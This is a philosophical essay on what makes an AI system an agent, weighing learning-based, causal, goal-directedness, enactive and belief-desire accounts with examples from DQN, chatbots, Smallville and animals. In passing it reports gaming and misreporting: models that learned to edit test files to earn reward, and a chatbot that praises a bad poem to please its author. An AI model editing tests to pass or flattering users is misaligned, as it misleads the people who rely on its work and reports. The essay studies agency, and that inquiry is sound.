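The main problem for this account is that engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough. If DQN then kept playing with fixed weights, its moves would no longer be actions, although it would play exactly as before. Most deployed chatbots would lose their agency on release, unless learning within the input is enough for agency. Yet a person who had lost all ability to learn would still be acting when they made tea. The account also implies that DQN is an agent before its first game, when its moves are random. Butlin points out that we need a theory of action anyway, because not everything an agent does is an action,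 and we can't tell from a system's ability to learn which of its outputs are actions.

Accounts based on reasoning in the moment do better here. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) takes a similar approach, defining agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system. It draws on Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely makes sense of an action and the reason that causes it. Someone at a dull party has a good reason to leave, but may leave because of a headache instead. To find the real reason, we need to know what is causing the behaviour now. But the paper also treats the origin of an objective as a key question in deciding whether a model has agency, so history still matters when we ask whether an objective is the system's own.

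Suppose a chess program, whose programmers supplied the rules and a formula for scoring positions, gives up its queen because its search has found a checkmate three moves later. If we move one pawn so that the opposing king can escape, the program keeps its queen. Butlin's account implies that the program isn't acting, yet it seems to differ from a maze robot that follows a fixed list of turns in just the way that matters. An account based on reasoning captures this difference. It also classifies the distilled student and its teacher alike, since both write out their working before they answer. But it excludes DQN, and it would have trouble with people's habits, such as changing gear while driving, which involve little reasoning in the moment.

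In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung gives each system a profile instead of applying a single test. The profile covers goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and the ability to act for reasons. The chess program would do well on planning and less well on autonomy. This describes the program better than a yes-or-no answer, but it doesn't give the boundary between agents and non-agents that Butlin is looking for.

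Butlin may already have a way to count the chess program as an agent. In the conclusion of the 2022 paper, Butlin writes that an agent's dispositions must arise from "processes of learning or reasoning" that are sensitive to instrumental value. Taken literally, the "or" includes planners, which the paper excludes elsewhere. Accepting this reading would let the chess program qualify by reasoning and would change little else. DQN would still qualify by learning, and AlexNet, the thermostat and the preprogrammed maze robot would still fail.

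### Innate behaviour

Butlin left it to later work to test the criterion on living things. Mammals should meet it. Rothschild cites evidence that dopamine signals in their brains track the difference between expected and actual reward, much like the temporal-difference error in Q-learning. Only some of an animal's outputs need to be of the right kind, so it can be an agent even if most of its behaviour is innate. But most animal species are insects and other invertebrates. Many of them can learn, though it is less clear how many learn to do things because of what those things make possible later.

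The criterion also works well for some parts of organisms, such as the immune system. Cells whose antibodies bind well to an invader multiply more, so the body's defences improve from feedback within one lifetime. But this process favours antibodies that bind well now, not those whose binding creates a later opportunity. The immune system therefore resembles a bandit learner and does not meet the criterion.

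Individual innate behaviours are a harder case for the instrumental view. Soon after hatching, still blind, a common cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest. It gains nothing immediately, but later it gets all the food. No earlier attempt taught it this, and it presumably isn't reasoning about future meals. On the instrumental view, then, the chick is not acting, even though pushing the eggs out looks far more like something it does than something that happens to it.

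When an egg lies outside a greylag goose's nest, the goose reaches over it and rolls it back with its bill. This movement fails the criterion only because the goose didn't learn it. The movement is also rigid, since the goose often finishes it even if someone removes the egg partway through. But Butlin counts a Q-learning system's choices as actions, even though the system also keeps choosing a2 for a while after the reward has gone.

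If natural selection counted as a suitable history, both birds would count as acting, and their genes would pass that history on much as copied weights do. But selection changes populations, so we would need a reason to call the chick, rather than the cuckoo population, an agent. Butlin's test requires that populations not count as agents.

Behaviour can also be partly innate and partly learned, and researchers could test which parts are learned. If they put each egg back after the chick pushed it out, the chick might repeat the same push every time, or it might try pushing differently and stick with whatever worked. In the second case, its later pushes would count as actions on the instrumental view, even though the first one would not.

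## Can agency be tested from behaviour or causal structure?

In the cuckoo chick experiment, researchers change what a push achieves and see whether the chick's pushing changes. They don't need to know the chick's past. Several accounts of agency rely on similar evidence about what a system does or would do, and don't require a history of learning. If these accounts are right, chatbots would be easier to test for agency, because outsiders can observe a chatbot's answers much more easily than its training.

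### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, who challenged Dretske's learning requirement, held that a system is an agent if we can predict its behaviour well from what he called the intentional stance. In this stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do what best serves those wants. Dennett distinguished this from the physical stance, in which we use the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that the system will work as designed. Few people could predict a chess program's next move from its circuits or code, but anyone who knows chess can predict that it will take an undefended queen, by assuming that it wants to win and sees the queen.

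The usual objection is that this counts too many things as agents. We can predict a thermostat perfectly by supposing that it wants the room at 68 degrees and believes the room is colder. We can even predict a rock by supposing that it wants to reach the bottom of the hill. One reply, suggested by Bennett's test for animals, is that the intentional stance has to reveal a pattern that simpler explanations miss. It does for the chess program, but not for the rock or the thermostat.

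This reply seems to make agency depend on the observer. An engineer with enough time could predict the chess program's moves from its code, and it would be strange if the program then stopped being an agent. A defender of the intentional stance can say that the pattern in the moves exists whether or not the engineer needs it. But then we have to know how complicated a pattern must be for a system to be an agent, and the stance provides no threshold.

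Chatbots do well if we test for agency by checking whether we can predict a system's behaviour from the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. If we ask one to find a cheap flight, we can usually predict what it will do by assuming that it wants to find one and believes what it has read. However, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers lack a systematic way to test whether attributing beliefs to a language model predicts what it will do in new circumstances.

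It is also hard to know which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we are fairly certain what animals want, so we can infer their beliefs from their behaviour. If a hungry dog walks past a bowl of food, it probably hasn't noticed the food. With a language model, we are unsure about both the beliefs and the desires. A chatbot that praises a terrible poem may want to be honest but misjudge the poem, or it may judge the poem correctly but want to please the poet. We also can't easily check what a chatbot says against what it does, because its only actions in a conversation are the things it says.

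The case for agency is weaker for a pretrained model. The model in the 60/40 example doesn't steer towards predictable text, so we predict it better by asking what usually comes next than by assuming that it wants its predictions to come true. When the text is about a person with beliefs and desires, the intentional stance helps us predict what the model will write, but the beliefs and desires belong to the character and change when the character does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, it doesn't follow that the model uses them intentionally.

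### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. On this definition, producing a good result is not enough for agency. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly will block the water as well as any plug, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

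They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is probably in the right-hand square, and the mouse chooses which way to go, but the floor is icy and it sometimes slides the opposite way. A change in either the cheese or the ice can change the best choice:

| Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of moving as intended | Chance of cheese if it aims right | Chance of cheese if it aims left |
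| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| 10% | 75% | 30% | 70% |
| 90% | 25% | 30% | 70% |

If the mouse aims right in the first case and left in the other two, its choice depends on what the choice leads to. It has to learn of the change somehow, for instance through repeated trials. The relevant change is in its general rule for choosing, which Kenton and colleagues distinguish from what happens on any one trial.

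The same method can separate what the mouse wants from what is only a means to it. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. A mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adapting to the ice, because its position had only instrumental value. A mouse that still adapts must care about where it ends up.

If a thermostat's heater is rewired to cool the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the temperature falls below 68 degrees, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they conclude that a reinforcement learning policy with frozen weights generally isn't an agent, because it won't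 adapt to new consequences, but the system that includes the training process is one.

The language model in our earlier example, trained by reinforcement learning, begins 30% of its answers with "Working:" and the rest with "Answer:". It was right 80% of the time after "Working:" and 20% of the time after "Answer:". If we reverse these success rates, perhaps with a length limit that cuts off most of the longer answers, the average reward becomes 0.62, and the advantage is −0.42 for "Working:" and +0.18 for "Answer:". Further training will then make "Working:" rarer, so the model together with its training process is an agent under the causal definition.

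Pretraining is harder to classify. If we change only what happens after the model's own words, retraining makes no difference, because the training text stays the same. The model in the earlier example will still choose word A 60% of the time. But its predictions have one consequence during training, which is their score. Suppose we reward the model with the probability it gave the correct word, instead of penalising it by the negative logarithm of that probability. If it gives A probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. Retraining would now teach it to choose A every time.

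So if the score counts as part of the world, a pretrained model together with its training process is also an agent, and so is AlexNet together with its training process. The causal definition doesn't require outputs to affect later inputs, since the mouse counts as an agent even though it makes only one choice. We could exclude both systems by saying that a training score isn't an effect on the world, but then it is hard to see why the reward in reinforcement learning should count, since it is also a number in a training program.

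Language models can also adapt without retraining. Kenton and colleagues remark that we can easily inform people of a change in the consequences of their actions by telling them. We can do the same with a chatbot. If we write in the prompt that long answers will be cut off, a good chatbot will immediately shorten its working. To the extent that it does this reliably, it qualifies as an agent by itself. A pretrained model may also adapt, but only when its input describes somebody who would.

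| System | Adapts by itself? | Adapts if we include the process that made it? | Agent on the instrumental view? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, through its designers | No |
| AlexNet | No | Yes, if its score counts as an effect | No |
| DQN with frozen weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planner with a supplied model | Yes, if someone updates the model | Yes | No |
| Pretrained language model | Only within its input | Yes, if its score counts as an effect | No, or borderline |
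| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | Often, within its input | Yes | Yes |

If retraining counts as adaptation, the causal definition comes close to Butlin's. Two restrictions would remove most of the remaining difference. The adaptation must come from the system's own learning rather than its designers' knowledge, which excludes the thermostat, and the relevant consequences must include later inputs, which excludes AlexNet. The main difference left is that the causal definition requires only that a system would adapt, while Butlin's original definition requires that it already has. A Q-learning program that nobody has run yet therefore meets the causal definition but not Butlin's.

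The two accounts can also disagree about what the agent is. Butlin counts DQN as an agent even after its training ends, because training shaped its moves. Kenton and colleagues define the agent as DQN together with its training process, so the agent no longer exists if nobody would ever train DQN again. Butlin's answer seems better for a program that is playing a game now, but the causal definition better explains why a program that is no longer being trained performs so badly when the game changes.

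### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found a technical problem with the causal test. The test requires the researcher to label some variables as general rules, such as how slippery the ice is, and others as particular events, such as where the mouse slides. The same situation can be described with or without these labels, but the test finds an agent only when they are present. They replaced the yes-or-no test with a measure based on Dennett's idea. Under this measure, a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing it pursues a certain goal.

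They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

MEG = max E[Σ (ln p(d | s) − ln(1/n))]

Here s is what the system observes, d is the choice it makes and n is the number of options. p(d | s) is the probability we would give to that choice if the system were pursuing the goal with a given level of competence but were otherwise as random as possible. We try every level of competence and keep the one that predicts best. E averages over the system's actual behaviour, and the sum runs over all its choices. Subtracting ln(1/n) removes the success we would get by guessing.

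Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG for cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident as always going towards it.

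Easy goals produce weaker evidence. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where wind can blow the system towards a cliff. When only one square counted as the goal, the best policy scored 37.8. When the goal covered a wider region, the best policy scored only 18.9, because many other policies would also have done well. When the researchers instead searched for whichever goal best explained the behaviour, the score stayed above 30, because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the region.

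But MEG doesn't solve the thermostat problem. A thermostat that always makes the uniquely best choice between on and off scores 0.69 each time, like the perfect mouse, and about 69 over 100 such choices. MEG was never meant to measure whether a system learned its behaviour, and it gives the same score to DQN and a perfect mimic in the same environment.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system whose outputs are fully determined by its inputs is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs, if we allow goals as specific as "write exactly this". To apply MEG to a chatbot, we therefore have to choose something its text might affect, such as whether a program works or a customer buys a product. A model could score highly for making programs work and close to zero for making sales, so MEG doesn't provide a single measure of how goal-directed a language model is.

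Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese where there is none. Nothing it does could bring it closer to cheese, so its search looks the same as aimless wandering. In another, a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, and it is unclear whether the mouse "pursues" the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues can fairly answer both examples by saying that MEG measures evidence. If all choices lead to the same result, the choices are not evidence of whether the mouse wanted that result.

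The objection about how finely to describe goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. These goals often predict the same behaviour. We can separate some of them by swapping the cheese for bread or making a quick win impossible, but there will always be finer distinctions that we haven't tested. Rajcic and Søgaard add that other agents make the calculation much harder. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the number of strategies to consider grows exponentially. This shows that goals are hard to measure, but it doesn't by itself show that there is no fact about what the mouse wants.

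### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. Their measure is:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

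Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model would build an 18 cm tower if it fully used its abilities. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3. A clumsier model that also builds a 17 cm tower scores 1 if that is the best it can do, so the measure doesn't simply reward skill.

The tests used text descriptions of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of four by about 0.5 cm. Repeated measurement has instrumental value because it makes a better tower possible, even though it doesn't move any blocks.

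In two more tasks, the model had to arrange blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In one it only had to name the arrangement. In the other it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. A final task combined everything. To estimate what each model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills separately. For example, they recorded a model's errors when it only had to measure a block, then simulated a builder that made errors of that size but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

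They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

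Long inputs didn't fully explain this shortfall. When the researchers led Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could have done. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

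These models are old, so their results are weak evidence of how today's models would score. The results are more useful for showing what the test measures. A model may stop measuring because its training also rewarded short answers, just as an animal may give up a chase to save energy, so a low score for the goal in the prompt might reflect another goal. A high score wouldn't establish agency in Butlin's sense, since a planner that never learned anything could use its abilities fully. Language models are goal-directed to different degrees on this measure, but that leaves open whether they are agents.

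A later test comes closer to the causal definition. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids written as text. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door that blocked the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

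So the model mostly adapted when the key lost its instrumental value, without any retraining. This supports calling it an agent on the causal definition. But when the researchers offered two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model still picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If it learned this from text about games, picking up the key isn't an action on the instrumental view. If it learned it because fetching keys had earned rewards, picking up the key is more like a habit that has continued after it stopped being useful.

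Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and got about 70% of the squares right. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The intentional stance requires evidence like this, which helps separate a system's beliefs from its desires. However, the researchers could change the model's choices only by altering its activity across all layers at once, so it isn't yet clear that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

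### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on which variables the researcher includes in the model. If we leave out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its final goal. Abel and colleagues argue that all judgements of agency are relative in this way, because each of the four properties they consider essential to agency depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

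An agent must be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. But a person feeling their way with a stick can count the stick as part of themselves or as part of the world. With a neural network, we can draw the boundary around all the layers or only the last few, treating the earlier layers as part of the environment that supplies their input. Where we draw the boundary can even change which policy is best.

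An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to meet this condition, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. Abel and colleagues draw on Kenton and colleagues on this condition, because whether we find an agent can depend on which causal variables we choose.

The third property is having goals or norms. Goals are difficult to identify from behaviour because any behaviour fits some goal. For example, every behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero, since no other behaviour would earn more. To say that a mouse wants cheese, we therefore need a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or goals that help us predict what the mouse will do.

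Finally, an agent must adapt its behaviour to its goals. A thermostat's output changes when the room gets colder, but its rule for responding to temperature stays the same. Whether it counts as adaptive therefore depends on whether a change in output is enough or the rule itself must change. The same is true of a DQN with frozen weights.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function that takes a history of signals and returns probabilities for its next action. It defines an environment the same way, except that the function returns probabilities for the next observation. If we swap the names of the signals, every agent becomes an environment and every environment becomes an agent. By these definitions alone, when DQN plays an Atari game, we could equally call the game the agent and DQN the environment.

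The instrumental view can answer part of this argument. Whatever we call the signals, DQN's responses changed because of the rewards that followed them, and the game's rules did not change in this way. DQN's learning history also helps to select a goal, because a reward that is always zero could never have shaped its moves, even though it is consistent with all of them. The view also specifies which changes matter: those that come from learning that is sensitive to instrumental value. Abel and colleagues could correctly reply that requiring this history is itself a choice of frame, but we can give reasons for that choice.

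How to divide up a system is a more serious problem for Butlin, because the verdicts on DQN and InstructGPT depend on it. If Abel and colleagues are right, "InstructGPT is an agent" is incomplete in the way "the train is moving" is. We would have to add "when we treat each token as an output and the text so far as its environment". Minimal agency would then not be a simple natural division between two kinds of thing.

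Even if agency depends on the choice of frame, some verdicts hold in many more frames than others, so they needn't be equally good. Abel and colleagues give no verdict on language models, and by their argument nobody can give one without choosing a frame. But the models that learned to edit test files qualify whether we treat each token, each command or each round of editing and testing as one output. In every case, the output changed what the model encountered next and earned its reward later. InstructGPT qualifies only if we divide its replies into tokens.

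## Does agency need life, or beliefs and desires?

If judgements of agency depend on where an observer draws a system's boundary, we might look for systems that make their own boundaries. A bacterium does this when its metabolism produces the membrane that separates it from the water around it. Enactive philosophers, who explain minds by how living things maintain themselves and deal with their surroundings, think agency begins with systems like this. On their view, a program that has learned to act for later rewards may still not be an agent.

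In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde compared definitions of agency from several fields. They found a common idea, of a system "doing something by itself according to some goals or norms", and spelled it out as three conditions:

1. The system is an individual. It produces itself, or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
2. The system has norms of its own. What counts as good or bad for it follows from what it needs to keep going.
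3. The interaction is asymmetrical. The system is the source of its behaviour, and it adjusts its dealings with the environment to suit its norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism constantly rebuilds it, sugar is good for it because sugar keeps that process going, and it swims towards more sugar under its own power. The third condition excludes cases in which something else meets the system's needs. When a nurse meets a patient's needs, for example, the patient hasn't acted.

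The bacterium meets the enactive conditions, but it inherited its way of swimming, so on the instrumental view it is not an agent unless it also learns. DQN is an agent on the instrumental view because it learned its moves, but it fails the enactive conditions because it does nothing to keep itself in existence.

### Why a chatbot fails the enactive conditions

In *Transforming Agency* (2024, revised March 2026), Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. People keep it running, and it is unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the network's fixed operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. Engineers choose the loss function or reward that sets its standard of success, and doing badly does not put its existence at risk. It also does nothing until someone sends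 it a prompt.

The third failure is only partial because the model's output becomes part of its input. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to an object rolling down a slope and able to reshape the ground ahead of it. Memory and tools give the model more control over where it goes. They also compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to keep pursuing his aims. This comparison helps explain why they don't think notes are enough for agency. The man already has a living body and concerns of his own, and his notes only help him act on those concerns.

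They call a chatbot's output "purpose-structured" because the model learned from text by people who had purposes, and "purpose-bound" because fine-tuning keeps it within limits that people find sensible. Neither makes the output purposeful. The first term fits a pretrained model well, for example when it plants a clue early in a mystery.

Some of their evidence fits reinforcement-trained models less well. They write that a chatbot can find its errors when asked but never realises them otherwise. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a counterexample, because it often writes "wait" and rechecks its work without being asked. They also say that a language model is not directly affected by its own activity. This is roughly true of released weights, but during reinforcement learning the model's own answers determine how its weights change.

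Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that a training program made those changes, using a reward somebody else chose. The disagreement is then about whether a goal from outside can become the system's own.

### Can a goal from training belong to the system?

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that a designer sets an agent's first goals, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature". The bacterium, for example, didn't choose to need sugar. People acquire many of their goals from parents and teachers, but we usually still regard those goals as their own. On Butlin's account, DQN's goal is also its own, because the results of its own moves shaped how it plays.

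An enactivist can answer that, wherever the goal comes from, success matters to a bacterium in a way that it doesn't matter to DQN. A bacterium that finds no sugar will die, whereas DQN can lose every game and remain as it was.

This difference is real, but it may not be a difference in agency. Imagine two copies of a program that trades shares. The first must pay for its computer time from its profits and shuts down if it runs out of money. The second has an owner who pays all its bills. The first comes closer to sustaining itself, although it still doesn't produce its own parts. If the two programs learned in the same way and make the same trades with the same results, it is hard to see why having to pay its own bills would make the first program's trades actions. That requirement seems more relevant to whether the program has anything to lose.

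People also act in ways that threaten their survival, such as running into a burning house to save a stranger. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this because they don't tie every norm to metabolism. They think a person is also a network of habits that sustains itself through the person's actions. A philosopher who struggles to write a good paper is maintaining an identity as a philosopher, and the standards for the paper come from that identity.

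Once norms can come from habits, however, the enactive conditions no longer clearly exclude trained systems. The habits of a model with frozen weights don't form a network that sustains itself, because they stay the same whether or not the model uses them, while a person's habits can fade without use. But a model that kept learning from its own behaviour might strengthen the habits it used and lose the others. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the failures they find as limitations of how current systems work, so even on their view an artificial agent may be possible.

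### A threshold that requires new goals

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil set out to describe agency without requiring life or consciousness. They start from the idea that some things are up to an agent. It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. They think an agent's actions must reflect its own individual experience, not only what kind of thing it is. They therefore disagree with the enactivists about whether single-celled organisms are agents, since these organisms regulate themselves but seem to react to things like light in a way that depends entirely on their kind.

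In their model, an agent's accessible history, adaptive repertoire and environment always influence what it does. Its accessible history is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its adaptive repertoire is the range of ways it can interact with things, which it can extend. The agent's actions change these factors in turn.

An agent must also develop goals beyond the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that wants food learns from other monkeys to crack it open with a stone. It may then start trying to crack open any object it finds. This new goal grew out of the monkey's pursuit of food, and natural selection, the monkey's designer, didn't supply it directly.

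They tested the model on two systems from 2023. Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built around GPT-4, can search the web, read technical documents, run code and operate laboratory equipment. When a person asks it to carry out a chemical reaction, it looks up the conditions, calculates the quantities and runs the experiment. It acts on the physical world, but it has a fixed set of tools and starts afresh after each task, so it lacks an accessible history.

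The characters in Smallville do have histories. A character that hears about Isabella's Valentine's party may change its plans for the day, and its memory of the party can affect its later plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that these characters fit the model inside the simulation. They doubt that the design would work as well in the real world, partly because the characters sometimes retrieve the wrong memory or invent events. Overall, they judged in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, but that a system with Smallville's memory and Coscientist's tools might be one, especially if it could adapt those tools or write new ones.

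Engineers can supply these missing parts. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, already stores each skill it works out and builds new skills from old ones. ReasoningBank carries lessons from one task to the next. So we can infer little from the 2024 verdict about a current system that has lasting memory and can write its own tools.

The requirement for new goals is harder to apply. If a plan to attend a party counts as a new goal, R-Max also forms one when it plans to visit s2 for the reward there, and anything that plans would pass this part of the test. If a new goal must instead outlast the reason for adopting it, as the monkey's interest in cracking things might, going to Isabella's party is weak evidence. Butlin's criterion doesn't require new goals of either kind, but it is stricter about how a history must influence actions. A character whose party failed might use the memory only to complain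 for weeks. Its history would influence its actions, but it would have learned nothing about how to hold a better party.

### Beliefs and desires in Smallville

On a familiar philosophical account, a person opens a window because they want fresh air and believe opening the window will let it in. If every action needs such a belief and desire, then a system that lacks either is not an agent, however much it learns. Anandi Hattiangadi relied on such a requirement when she told the 2026 symposium that language models are not agents.

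Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some language agents have beliefs and desires. Their main example is a character like Isabella, whose files contain sentences about what she has seen and what she wants. They compare her with what the leading theories of belief and desire require.

| Theory | What it takes to want something | Does Isabella want to hold a party? |
| --- | --- | --- |
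| Dispositional | A tendency to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true | Yes, since she invites guests and asks what they would like to do |
| Interpretationist | Behaviour that makes sense as a rational attempt to get it | Yes, since the party explains what her many conversations have in common |
| Representational | An inner state that is about it and has the right effects on behaviour | Yes, since a sentence in her files plays this role |
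| Hedonic | A tendency to feel pleasure when it seems to be happening | Only if she can feel pleasure |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the "language of thought" of such a system is English. They allow that a theory closely modeled on human psychology might exclude the system, because its inner workings are so different from ours. They are less confident that a language model without this software is an agent, because its desires may not be stable enough.

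On the dispositional theory, much simpler systems can have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on some versions, a basic reinforcement learning program has beliefs if its responses to changes in its environment promote its goals. By that standard, DQN would have beliefs. If beliefs and desires require so little, an account of agency based on them may not differ much from the causal definition or the intentional stance.

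The theories could also attribute beliefs and desires to too many things. A marionette could move exactly as if it wanted to reach the other side of the stage. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that it has no beliefs or desires because the explanation for each movement depends on the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They therefore add the condition that we must be able to explain a system's behaviour without appealing to someone else's mental states about that behaviour.

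*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* argues that Microsoft fails this condition. When Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and does so because of beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. Characters in novels fail it too. According to the paper, language agents meet the condition because no designer's beliefs about a particular output explain that output.

We have to read the condition carefully, or it will exclude people. When a soldier salutes on a sergeant's order, the sergeant's wish helps explain the salute, but the soldier still acts, because the order works through the soldier's own beliefs and desires. Similarly, a chatbot that follows a user's instructions is not automatically a marionette.

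But one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own examples counts against the claim that Isabella has beliefs and desires. They imagine a novelist who gives each character a full set of beliefs and desires, then works out what a person like that would do at every stage of the story and writes it down. They deny that the characters actually have beliefs and desires. Smallville works in much the same way, with one language model in the novelist's place.

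If the model has beliefs about what Isabella would do, then it resembles the novelist, and Isabella is more like a character it controls. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the model is part of Isabella, since they compare it to a cerebral cortex, but it would be odd for a whole town to share one cortex. They could also reply that the model has no mental states, so it doesn't control Isabella as a novelist controls a character. But on this second reply, the more of a mind the model has, the weaker the case that Isabella has beliefs and desires.

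The instrumental view avoids this problem because it doesn't require us to decide whose beliefs explain Isabella's behaviour.

### Radioman

Butlin agrees with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that Smallville's characters are agents, but doubts that they have desires. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin grants in a 2024 paper that language agents represent their goals explicitly, which brings them a step closer to desire than animals or standard reinforcement learning systems. But Butlin argues that representing a goal and acting on it are not enough for desire.

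The argument uses Radioman, a character the philosopher Warren Quinn described in 1993. Radioman is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good in having the radio on. The state is cut off from everything else he cares about. It combines with his beliefs to cause behaviour, as a desire would, but it seems to give him no reason to turn on radios. Butlin takes this to show that ordinary desires do more than steer behaviour towards a result.

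Butlin proposes two further conditions. The first is that the system must use the desire in practical reasoning, which means that the way it chooses actions must be subject to the standard that those actions serve its objectives. A pretrained model's function is to predict text, so it isn't clear that it reasons about what to do, even when its output reads like such reasoning. But it might have acquired the function of practical reasoning while learning to predict text.

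Reinforcement learning on long tasks makes the first condition easier to meet. Training that rewards a model for fixing whatever fault the prompt describes preserves habits that achieve the stated goal. The model then seems to have the function of choosing steps that serve the goal in its prompt. The case for attributing this function would be weaker if the model had only learned to imitate people with goals.

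Butlin's second condition is that desires must arise and change through processes that tend to make them fit together. In people, a shared system of rewards shapes many desires at once. Frustration can lead us to give up a desire that conflicts with another, and we can also endorse or suppress desires after thinking about them. Smallville's characters fail this condition because their goals never change.

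The second condition seems to demand more than the example supports. Radioman's state is strange because it is isolated now, however he came to have it. Suppose a blow to the head causes someone to want to paint. The person enjoys painting, gives up other hobbies to make time for it, and stops when a friend needs help. This seems to be a real desire, even though it didn't arise through a process that tends to make desires fit together. Butlin could say that the later adjustments are what matter. In that case, a goal that a designer wrote could also become a desire if the system weighed it against its other goals and could revise it.

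To distinguish real desires from compulsions, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest that a system is genuinely attracted to an action only when its disposition to perform the action comes from reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. This excludes mindless habits. But Radioman can reason that he must cross the room to reach the radio. Turning it on is his basic goal, and nothing in the proposal explains what makes a basic goal more than a compulsion.

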